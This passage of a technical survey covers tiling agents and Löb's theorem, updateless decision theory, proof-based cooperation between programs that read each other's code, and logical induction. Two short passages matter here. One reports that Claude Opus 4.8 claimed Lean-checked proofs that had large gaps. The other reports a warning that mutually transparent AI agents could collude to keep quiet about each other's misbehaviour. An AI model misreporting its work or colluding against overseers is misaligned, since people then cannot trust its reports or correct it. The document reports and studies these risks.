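5. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves the sentence in step 4 only if it already proves b → S.

If $T$ proved □P → P for every sentence P, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. So A cannot rely on this principle, and can approve B only if A has checked in advance every action B might take, which defeats the purpose of building B. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper on tiling agents.

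A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggested that A should only have to prove that B acts on proofs in $T$ and never builds an agent without the same restriction. A can check this by reading B's code but, as the commenter recognised, no later agent could then adopt a better logic. A would also be approving B for following the rule, without having proved that the rule leads to safe results.

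A can avoid the obstacle by giving B a weaker system. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, and let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus every sentence of the form "if $T_0$ proves P, then P". $T_2$ extends $T_1$ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses $T_3$ can approve a successor that uses $T_2$, which can approve one that uses $T_1$, which can approve one that uses $T_0$. The last agent can't approve a successor on these grounds. An agent that starts at $T_{1000}$ can have at most 1,000 generations of successors, and each generation can prove less than the one before. Numbering the systems with infinite ordinals still allows only finitely many generations, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

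### Chains that never run down

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions of an endless chain of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of proof strength. One such chain uses ZF, a standard system of set theory. Agent $n$ uses a system $T_n$, which consists of ordinary arithmetic plus the principle that if none of the first $n$ proofs in ZF, in a fixed numbering, reaches a contradiction, then everything $T_{n+1}$ proves is true. Agent $n$ checks those $n$ proofs, finds no contradiction, and concludes that it can trust agent $n+1$.

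This avoids Gödel's theorem because the agents cannot rule out that ZF is inconsistent. If the first contradiction were proof number $m$, the principle would do nothing in $T_m$, which would be plain arithmetic. $T_{m-1}$ would then be right to trust $T_m$, and so on back to the start of the chain. ZF can prove all this. So if one of these systems were inconsistent, ZF could prove its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent. All the systems are therefore consistent if ZF is.

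The other construction uses a number κ whose value no agent ever learns. Each agent accepts its successor's theorems with κ − 1 in place of κ.

Researchers later looked for environments in which such agents can tile. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) showed that causal graphs with a specific structure are one example.

### Systems that verify their own soundness

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, began with a simpler case, in which a machine may take some action once it has proved a sentence P. The machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same system. When the assistant reports that it has proved P, the machine can't act on the report, because it knows only that P has a proof (□P), not that P is true. It has to recheck the assistant's proof line by line, even though it already knows the check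 will succeed.

Letting □P permit whatever P permits doesn't cover every case. Let P(n) be "proof number n does not reach 0 = 1". The machine can prove that every P(n) has a proof, because either proof n doesn't reach 0 = 1, which a finite calculation confirms, or the system is inconsistent and proves everything. But the machine can't prove that P(n) holds for every n, because that would prove its own system's consistency. It also gets stuck if it proves "P or □P" without knowing which holds.

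Weaver's solution adds a predicate As(P), read "P is assertible", which means that P has a perfect rational justification. The extended system contains P → As(P) but not As(P) → P. It also contains an axiom stating that all its other axioms are assertible. The system can then prove, line by line, that every step of any of its proofs is assertible, and therefore that all its theorems are. Weaver also adds a rule that As(P) permits every action that P permits. The machine can now act on the assistant's report, and the solution also works in the two harder cases.

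Löb's theorem doesn't block this because the system can't infer P from As(P). Suppose a sentence L states that L is not assertible. The system refutes L, but no contradiction follows. If the system also contained As(L) → L, it would prove both L and its negation. Weaver also has to drop the law of excluded middle ("P or not P") for sentences about assertibility.

The safety of this method depends on the original system being sound, meaning that its axioms are true. Weaver shows that if they are, the extended system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency is not enough, because arithmetic plus the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" is a consistent system whose extension proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. The machine can't establish that its original system is sound, so the designer has to vouch for it.

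An assistant that only looks for proofs is easier to trust than a successor that acts. For successors, Weaver uses a sequence of numbers with $\kappa_1=\kappa_2+1$, $\kappa_2=\kappa_3+1$ and so on. Agent 1 may act if it proves that the goal is assertible $\kappa_1$ times over, and agent 2 if it proves that the goal is assertible $\kappa_2$ times over. Each added layer of assertibility weakens the claim, because P implies As(P) but As(P) doesn't imply P, so agent 2 faces the stricter test. Agent 1 can show only that agent 2's conclusion is assertible, which adds one layer to $\kappa_2$. That gives the $\kappa_1$ layers agent 1 needs to approve agent 2. Ordinary whole numbers can't go down by one forever, but the axioms are consistent because any finite number of them can hold together. Weaver suggests thinking of $\kappa_1$ as an unspecified, very large number, and doubts that the problem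 has a standard solution as posed.

### The procrastination paradox

In 2013 Yudkowsky described a case in which an agent fails to achieve its goal because it trusts its later self. The goal is for somebody to press a button at some time, no matter when. At each step, the agent presses the button unless it can prove that it will do so later. Let $G_t$ be the sentence "the agent presses the button at time $t$ or later", and suppose the agent's system proves □P → P for every P.

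1. At time 1, the agent considers what it will do at time 2. If it presses the button then, $G_2$ is true.
2. If it doesn't press at time 2, that is because it has proved $G_3$.
3. The agent trusts its own proofs, so $G_3$ would be true, and therefore $G_2$ would be too.
4. The agent has now proved $G_2$, so it doesn't press the button at time 1.
5. The same argument works at every later time, and the agent never presses the button.

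Löb's theorem already shows that such a system is inconsistent. But the paradox also applies to the endless ZF chain, whose systems are consistent if ZF is. Each agent $n$ trusts $T_{n+1}$, so it proves that a later agent will press the button and leaves the job to its successors. In the world their systems describe, ZF turns out to be inconsistent at some point, and the agent there presses the button because it has no one left to trust. If ZF is consistent, that point never comes, so no agent presses the button and every agent in the chain has proved something false.

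Weaver's chain of acting agents has the same weakness. Activating the next agent is a permitted action, so the agents can keep passing the task on forever. Weaver's guarantee against false conclusions covers any fixed number of layers of assertibility, so it does not cover $\kappa_1$, which is not a fixed number.

The finite chain from $T_3$ down to $T_0$ avoids the paradox. The last agent has no successor, so it presses the button, and the earlier agents were right to wait. The loss of proof strength helps here because it forces the chain to end.

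### Logics without positive introspection

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) approaches the problem through the logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief. The proof of Löb's theorem also works for knowledge and belief if the agent believes every theorem of the logic, believes whatever follows from its beliefs, and has positive introspection. Positive introspection, the counterpart of □A → □□A, means that if the agent believes P, it believes that it believes P. The standard logics of knowledge and belief meet all these conditions, so adding self-referential sentences makes them inconsistent.

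Ahrenbach proposes two logics without positive introspection. In the first, an agent believes P only if it doesn't rule out that it knows P. The second requires only that the agent's knowledge doesn't rule this out. Neither logic yields Löb's theorem by the usual derivation.

But both of Ahrenbach's logics still contain the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. Even without positive introspection, this axiom makes them inconsistent if they allow a sentence L that amounts to "I do not know L". If the agent knew L, then L would be true and the agent would not know it. So the agent doesn't know L, which makes L true. This argument is a proof of L within the logic, so the agent also knows L. The contradiction is a form of the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. Ahrenbach insists that a realistic logic must allow such sentences.

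This argument doesn't apply to belief, since beliefs can be false. But a similar problem appears if the agent also believes of every P that "if I believe P, then P is true". Let L now be "I do not believe L". The agent reasons that if it believed L, L would be true, so it wouldn't believe L. It therefore believes that it doesn't believe L, which means it believes L. This conclusion is a theorem, so the agent also believes that it believes L, which contradicts its earlier belief. Dropping positive introspection doesn't give the agent the general self-trust it needs to approve a successor.

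### Estimates in place of proofs

Löb's theorem is about proof. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that it doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. An agent may be able to trust a successor's estimates without proving that each one is right.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues explored this idea in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024). A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity $Y$ and an informal argument π about it, and returns an estimate $G(Y\mid\pi)$. They argue that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors:

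$$G\big(Y-G(Y\mid\pi)\,\big|\,\pi\big)=0$$

If an estimator outputs 40 but predicts that this is 5 too low, it should have output 45. A stronger condition is that its current estimate should equal its best guess of what it would estimate after processing arguments it hasn't yet seen. This is a form of Vingean trust, because the estimator relies on a better-informed version of itself whose conclusions are not yet available to it. Checking whether a given estimator meets these conditions is often hard, and nobody has built a general one that does. Logical inductors satisfy a self-trust theorem, but only in the limit.

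### Tiling for updateless agents

An updateless agent is a natural candidate for tiling, since it already acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to act. Demski and colleagues examine two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT). UDT 1.0 chooses the best action separately for each observation $o$, using the agent's original beliefs $p$, while UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once:

$$\text{UDT 1.0:}\quad \pi^*(o)=\arg\max_a E_p\big(u\mid \pi^*(o)=a\big)$$

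$$\text{UDT 1.1:}\quad \pi^*=\arg\max_\pi E_p\big(u\mid \pi^*=\pi\big)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the agent's actual policy and $u$ is its utility. For example, suppose an agent has to press a red or green button twice. You tell it which try it is on, and you wipe its memory of the first press before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 picks green twice. Under UDT 1.0, an agent that assigns probability $q$ to pressing red on the other try values red at $5q$ and green at $10(1-q)$, so it presses red if $q$ is above 2/3.

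A tiling theorem for UDT 1.1 is easy to prove. Any policy that includes self-modification leads to the same outward behaviour as some policy without it, so if rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the agent can't gain by modifying itself. But Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 settles every future action in a single calculation, so the agent never has to trust a later self whose choices it hasn't already made.

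The main result concerns UDT 1.0. Suppose an agent observes $o$ and could modify itself to take action $b$ if it later observes $o'$. The theorem assumes that each modification fixes only one such action.

1. The modification is worth the same as pretending to make it and then taking $b$ anyway. This is a fairness assumption.
2. That is worth no more than the best possible pair of actions at $o$ and $o'$.
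3. The agent expects to do at least that well if it acts at $o$ now and, at $o'$, takes whichever action belongs to the best pair.
4. It is certain that this is also the action UDT 1.0 would choose at $o'$. This assumption rules out cases like the two buttons.
5. It knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 at $o'$. So the modification is worth no more than its best ordinary action at $o$.

The agent knows which rule it will follow later but not which action the rule will choose, so this is a case of Vingean trust. Step 3 is the weak point because it requires the agent to value its future choice correctly before knowing what it will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The proof also requires the agent to have consistent beliefs about its own beliefs. Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches.

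Before this work, UDT's ability to tile was only a conjecture. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* raised an objection that the theorem doesn't settle. The commenter argued that the conjecture is probably false, because an agent deciding whether to modify itself faces a different decision from the one its later self will face. If so, the two decisions could carry different evidence about what other agents will do, and the fairness assumption in step 1 would fail.

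According to *Understanding Trust project update*, Demski's first paper put self-modifying actions in a separate category and assumed that they always work, while the second, *Communication & Trust* (2025), allows that any action might disrupt the agent's computation. Demski considers this change an incremental improvement.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned follow-up, addresses step 3. If the agent undervalues its future choice by at most ε, modifying itself looks better by at most ε. For an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly and learns from the results, this error averages out to zero. But to guarantee the best outcome without further assumptions about the environment, the agent must keep trying every pair of actions. A predictor that penalises a policy rather than single random acts, like the interviewer of the would-be security guard,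 could still mislead it.

In early 2026, while preparing another tiling theorem, Demski defended updatelessness in *Coherent Care*. Demski argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't set those decisions against one another. But an updateless agent has to judge every policy by a prior, and it is unclear what that prior should contain, for example which mathematical truths. Demski suggests that this is a serious problem when humans and AI systems have to trust each other despite describing the world in different terms.

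Demski has since given decision theory a lower priority, according to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS. The new project is about when one logical inductor should trust another. The first represents human scientific and philosophical progress, the second represents progress in AI, and both update on what they learn.

*What comes with cheap math* describes Demski's work on this problem with Anson Berns. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to develop proofs and check them in Lean, a proof-checking language. Several times, Demski found large gaps between the proofs the AI reported and what Lean had checked. Even if all the results hold, the modeled agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and ignores self-fulfilling forecasts.

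## Cooperation between programs that read each other's source code

An agent that builds a successor has to predict the successor's behavior from its code. Two programs playing a game can predict each other's behavior in the same way. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to trusting a successor, but it lets these two programs cooperate.

In the open-source prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then outputs C (cooperate) or D (defect). The players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the ordinary game, a player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. In the open-source game, a program's move can depend on its opponent's code, so a player who submits a different program may also change the opponent's move. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined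 a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Against CliqueBot, another CliqueBot earns 2 and any other program earns at most 1, so two CliqueBots are in equilibrium. But this cooperation is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one program's code is enough to make both defect. A list of approved opponents would cover only programs that the designer had thought of. Running the opponent's code to see what it does doesn't immediately solve the problem either, because if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes.

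### FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that use proofs about their opponents to decide whether to cooperate. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

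Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is less obvious because each cooperates only if it proves that the other will, so one might expect both searches to fail. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. From the code of the two programs, □A → B and □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of A and a proof of B.
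3. So if "A and B" has a proof, both programs cooperate, which makes "A and B" true. Peano arithmetic can prove this itself: □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

The argument doesn't work for defection, because a FairBot defects when its search for a proof fails, not when it proves something. The argument also doesn't require the two programs to have the same code, so FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate too.

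### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets a payoff of 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think this is a real flaw, because many things in the world behave like CooperateBot. Their example is a cold virus, which could mutate and put its host in hospital but almost never does. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, but people don't feel obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

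PrudentBot cooperates only if it proves in Peano arithmetic that its opponent cooperates with it, and also proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. It therefore defects against CooperateBot, which cooperates with every program, including DefectBot.

PrudentBot needs a stronger system for the second test. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system would prove everything, so showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove itself. PrudentBot therefore uses PA+1, which is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The table gives each match-up, with the payoff to the program on the left.

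| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Both cooperate (2) | Both defect (1) | Both cooperate (2) | Both cooperate (2) |
| PrudentBot | Only PrudentBot defects (3) | Both defect (1) | Both cooperate (2) | Both cooperate (2) |

PrudentBot needs to check how its opponent treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues show that any program of this kind that looks only at how its opponent treats it, and that provably cooperates with FairBot, also cooperates with CooperateBot. They also show that no program does best against every opponent. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that it can prove cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot.

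### Proofs of limited length

FairBot can't run on a real computer as it stands, because against DefectBot it would search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. A real program has to stop at some limit, say proofs of $k$ characters, and defect if it has found nothing. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and later work calls it DupocBot.

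Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists but not that it fits within $k$ characters. Raising the limit doesn't obviously help, because $k$ is part of the code that the proof is about, and the proof's length might grow as fast as $k$. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DupocBots would do, and around 95% guessed that they would reach the limit without finding a proof and defect.

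Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that two DupocBots cooperate if their limit $k$ is large enough. The notation $\Box_n P$ means "P has a proof of at most $n$ characters", and $p(k)$ is a statement about the number $k$, such as "two DupocBots with limit $k$ cooperate".

$$\text{If } T \text{ proves } \forall k\,\big(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k)\to p(k)\big),\ \text{ then for some } \hat k,\ T \text{ proves } \forall k>\hat k\;\,p(k).$$

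For DupocBot, $f(k)$ is $k$. In general, $f(k)$ has to grow faster than $\mathcal{E}(c\log k)$ for every constant $c$, where $\mathcal{E}(n)$ is an upper bound on the length of the proof $T$ needs to confirm that a given proof of $n$ characters is valid. Critch expects $\mathcal{E}(n)$ to be roughly proportional to $n$ in practical proof systems, in which case $f(k)$ only has to grow faster than every multiple of $\log k$.

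The logarithm appears because $T$ proves a single general statement that covers every large $k$, and that proof has a fixed length. Applying the statement to a particular $k$ requires writing $k$ down, which takes about $\log_2 k$ binary digits. For example, a limit of $10^{100}$ characters takes only 333 binary digits. The limit therefore grows much faster than the length of the proof, so the proof fits within the limit once $k$ exceeds some threshold $\hat k$.

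Critch's result also covers programs that are not copies of each other. Suppose each of two programs cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other does, and each allows longer proofs when its opponent's source code is longer. Then both cooperate whenever their limits on proof length are large enough. Critch and colleagues also describe a probabilistic version, which cooperates with probability $q$ if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least $q$. With $q$ = 0.95, two such programs both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

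A causal decision theorist might object that a DupocBot would gain by printing D at the last moment, after its opponent has finished its proof. Critch replies that this outcome is logically impossible. A program that would print D has different code, and no sound proof from that code could show that it cooperates.

Löb's theorem can also produce defection. By the same argument, two CupodBots ("cooperate unless proof of defection") with a large limit on proof search each prove that the other will defect, so both defect, even though their rule sounds friendlier than DupocBot's. Critch and colleagues suggest that this could happen to human institutions, and that two organisations that cooperate only because neither understands the other well may start defecting once each can see how the other works.

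It is still unclear how large $k$ has to be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists an explicit threshold for two FairBots as an open problem. The search can also be slow, since trying every string in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the search order, so programs that try the right proof first would cooperate in a fraction of a second. This works only if the programs' designers know roughly which proof to look for.

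### Programs that simulate each other

A program can simulate its opponent instead of using logic, as long as it sometimes acts without simulating. The ε-grounded FairBot, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019, cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain ends after 1/ε levels on average, or 20 levels if ε is 0.05. The innermost program cooperates, and every program above it copies that move.

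A program that always defects against the grounded FairBot gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. With ε at 0.05 that is 1.1, so defecting does worse than cooperating, which gets 2. The grounded FairBot isn't strictly unexploitable, though, because it still cooperates with a defector 5% of the time.

The method is harder to use with three players. Each program has to simulate two others, so the number of simulations can grow faster than random stopping ends them. One solution is for all the programs to use the same random sequence to determine when to stop. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that programs with separate random sequences can't reach every outcome covered by a full "folk theorem", roughly any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. The equilibria they do reach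 survive changes to a program's code that don't affect its behaviour, unlike CliqueBot's.

Oesterheld argued that simulation also takes less computation than searching for proofs. Critch and colleagues disagree, because a well-designed proof search can try self-fulfilling statements first and skip the chain of simulations.

### Machine-checked match-ups

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) specifies an exact proof system for the theory of programs with limited proofs and formalizes the theory in Lean. AI agents wrote most of the formalization, which is about 159,000 lines long. Critch and colleagues had assumed that checking a proof inside the system takes a proof of proportional length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough for DupocBot to cooperate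 with itself.

Duclaux and colleagues also proved what Critch and colleagues had only conjectured, that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates. Swapping C and D everywhere in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot. In the new proof system, making the same swap throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' searches therefore succeed or fail together, so the programs make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. Critch and colleagues had considered this symmetry but noted that a proof checker need not treat C and D alike. Duclaux and colleagues' result applies to the system they built, which does treat them alike.

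Another program, DIMCID, defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit on proof length, DIMCID defects against everyone. This includes CooperateBot, although Critch and colleagues had set an easy exercise to show that DIMCID cooperates with it. If DIMCID defects, "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true because its first half is false. A short proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The five-and-ten agent takes the $5 for the same reason. The result also settles the game between DupocBot and DIMCID, in which both defect.

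Of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, including each program against itself, 69 have been decided. The outcomes of the other nine depend on how hard it is to prove that a search fails. For example, a program might cooperate if it finds a proof of at most $k$ characters that it defects, and otherwise defect. Its search can't succeed, because the program would then cooperate, making the proved statement false. So the program defects, but no proof of this fits within $k$ characters.

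PrudentBot has this problem because, to cooperate with a copy of itself, it must prove that the copy defects against DefectBot, and so that the copy's search fails. In the version that Duclaux and colleagues study, both of PrudentBot's searches have the same limit $k$. Whether the proof fits within this limit depends on whether the proof system can show, in about $k$ characters, that it contains no contradiction of about that length. Nobody knows whether it can. If it can, two PrudentBots cooperate; otherwise they defect. Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to carry over to limited proofs with the right parameters, but the question is still open for this version of PrudentBot.

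### Seeing only part of the opponent

Programs rarely see all of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over possible opponents. They prove that if each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to its opponent, non-random program equilibria produce only the equilibrium outcomes of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

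The experiments used eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot. Each program cooperates if the probability it assigns to opponents with which it would cooperate is at least a certain threshold, called its caution level. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium, for signals based on how programs behave and for signals based on how their code looks.

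| Caution level | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Code | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. Every population at or above these thresholds ended in full cooperation, and none below them did. The thresholds apply only to these eight programs, and only if the short consistency proofs above don't exist. If the proofs do exist, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but each caution level no longer has a single threshold.

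### Objections and replies

All the proof-based results depend on the proof system, but according to Barasz and colleagues, two FairBots don't need the same one. It is enough that both systems contain a common core in which the Löbian argument works. A FairBot using PA+1 even cooperates with one that uses Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. But the false axiom makes the second FairBot exploitable. It would cooperate with an agent whose rule is "cooperate if and only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", and that agent in fact defects. To avoid such exploitation, each player needs its own proof system to be sound.

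There are also many equilibria, including one between two DefectBots, because nothing earns more than 1 against a program that always defects. One reply is that different cooperative programs often cooperate with each other. For example, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that grounded FairBots with different values of ε are in a cooperative equilibrium. The simulated populations are also encouraging, since all 1,000 random starting populations of the eight programs reached full cooperation when the programs could see each other fully. Adding two programs designed to defect against DupocBot or CupodBot reduced this only to 97.5%.

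I think these replies are good for the prisoner's dilemma, where there is one obvious outcome to cooperate on, but they don't help much when players want different outcomes. Barasz and colleagues note that programs like FairBot turn other games into bargaining problems without solving those problems. They find it much harder to imagine three programs agreeing on how to split a prize that they lose unless a majority accepts a split.

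Cooperation between the players can be bad for everyone else. Levine warns that AI agents able to read each other could collude against the people they work for, in ways those people can't detect. Duclaux and colleagues study transparency with this case in mind. If two AI systems are supposed to report each other's misbehaviour, and each is tempted to report, then mutual cooperation means that both keep quiet. They propose controlling how much such systems can learn about each other. This could be difficult, because publishing a system's code for people to inspect also lets other systems read it.

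## Logical induction

FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and it treats all failed searches alike. Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a finer judgment, such as a probability that the program will cooperate, before it has found a proof either way. The program's code already determines its move, so the agent isn't missing any observation. The agent has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about something that follows from what it knows but that it hasn't yet worked out.

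### Why ordinary probability has no room for it

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to be unsure what a computer will output. You may know the program but not its input, perhaps because the input depends on a coin toss you didn't see. Or you may know both but not have had time to work out the answer. For example, if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, you can find out by thinking, without looking at anything.

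Probability theory works well for the coin, but it fails for the digit because of one of its basic laws, that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is even. That follows from arithmetic alone, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be just as certain that the digit is even. By the same reasoning, every theorem must have probability 1 from the start, however long its shortest proof is.

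The standard argument for the laws of probability also requires you to know every logical fact. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out, and Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that you are safe from Dutch books only if your degrees of belief obey the laws. But a bookie who knows a logical fact you are unsure of can sell you a bet on it that is certain to lose. Garrabrant and colleagues require only safety from bookies whose computing time is also limited.

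The hard part of assigning probabilities to logical sentences is making them reasonable before you have proofs. It is easy to be right about every theorem eventually, since you could give every sentence probability 0 and change it to 1 when you find a proof.

### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 70%.

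A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq D_3 \ldots$, where $D_n$ contains the theorems proved by day $n$. For example, $D_n$ could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. A market computably assigns a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ to each sentence $\varphi$ on each day $n$.

A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy each day. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day $n$ is at most some polynomial in $n$, such as $n^3$. The strategy is a formula that gives the number of shares to buy or sell of each sentence in a finite list, based on all prices so far, including today's. The formula must be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price makes only a tiny change in the order. For example, a trader can buy 0.7 − p shares of φ, where p is today's price, which means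 buying 0.2 shares at 50 cents and selling 0.1 at 80 cents. It cannot buy one share when p is below 0.5 and sell one otherwise, because the order would jump at 0.5.

The value of a trader's holdings depends on which sentences are true, and many of these have not yet been proved or disproved. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything proved so far true. The value of the holdings under such a labelling is a plausible worth. Suppose a trader pays $5 for ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents. At first the plausible worth of this trade ranges from −$5, if both sentences are false, to $15, if both are true. Once the deductive process proves "φ or ψ", at least ten of the shares must pay $1 each, so the trader is at least $5 ahead, even if neither φ nor ψ is ever proved.

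A trader exploits the market if its plausible worths have a lower limit but no upper limit. In symbols, if $T_i$ is its trade on day $i$ and $\mathbb{W}$ is a labelling, the set

$$\Big\{\,\mathbb{W}\big(T_1+\cdots+T_n\big)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\text{ is consistent with }D_n\Big\}$$

is bounded below but not above. Without the lower bound, a trader could count as successful merely by staking larger and larger sums.

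A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. "Efficiently computable" here means computable in polynomial time, which is a convenient but not essential choice. A stricter time limit on traders would give an inductor that takes less compute to run but misses more patterns.

### Finding the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process by giving an algorithm for one. On day $n$, the algorithm does the following.

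1. Enumerate the traders. The algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. It runs each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows, and if no valid strategy has come out by then, it counts the program as making no trade. Every efficient trader is somewhere on this list. On day $n$ the algorithm uses only the first $n$ entries.
2. Cap their losses. For each trader and each whole number $b$, the algorithm makes a copy with a budget of $b$ dollars. It shrinks any trade that could push the copy's plausible worth below $-b$.
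3. Combine them. The algorithm adds all the copies into one large trader, in which trader $k$ with budget $b$ has weight $2^{-k-b}$.
4. Set the prices. The algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing, whatever the truth turns out to be.

After the first three steps, the algorithm only has to avoid being exploited by one trader, the combined trader. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so a copy of it with a large enough budget makes exactly the same trades. For example, the copy of trader 3 with a budget of $4 has a weight of 1/128, so when it has made $1,280, it has added $10 to the combined trader's worth. All the other copies together can lose at most $2, because their weighted budgets add up to no more than that. So if any efficient trader has unlimited gains, the combined trader does too.

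The prices come from a rule that adjusts each price by the size of the combined trader's order. If the trader would buy 0.1 shares of φ at today's prices, the rule raises the price of φ by 0.1. If it would sell, the rule lowers the price. The rule never moves a price below $0 or above $1. It is continuous because the trading strategies are, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also guaranteed an accurate forecast for the road under construction, guarantees a set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, any shares the combined trader buys cost $1 and any it sells bring in $0, so it can't make money on these trades.

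Take a single sentence and just two traders. One has weight 1/2 and buys 0.7 − p shares, and the other has weight 1/4 and buys 0.4 − p. Together they buy

$$\tfrac12(0.7-p)+\tfrac14(0.4-p)=0.45-0.75\,p,$$

which is zero when p is 0.6. At a price of 60 cents, the more optimistic trader's weighted order is to buy 0.05 shares, the other's is to sell 0.05, and the two cancel.

The exact solution may be irrational, so the algorithm tries sets of rational prices until it finds one at which the combined trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. The combined trader's gains over all days therefore total at most one dollar, so neither it nor any efficient trader exploits the market.

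The algorithm has two advantages over the traders. It receives their strategies for each day before it sets that day's prices, and it can use far more computing time than any trader.

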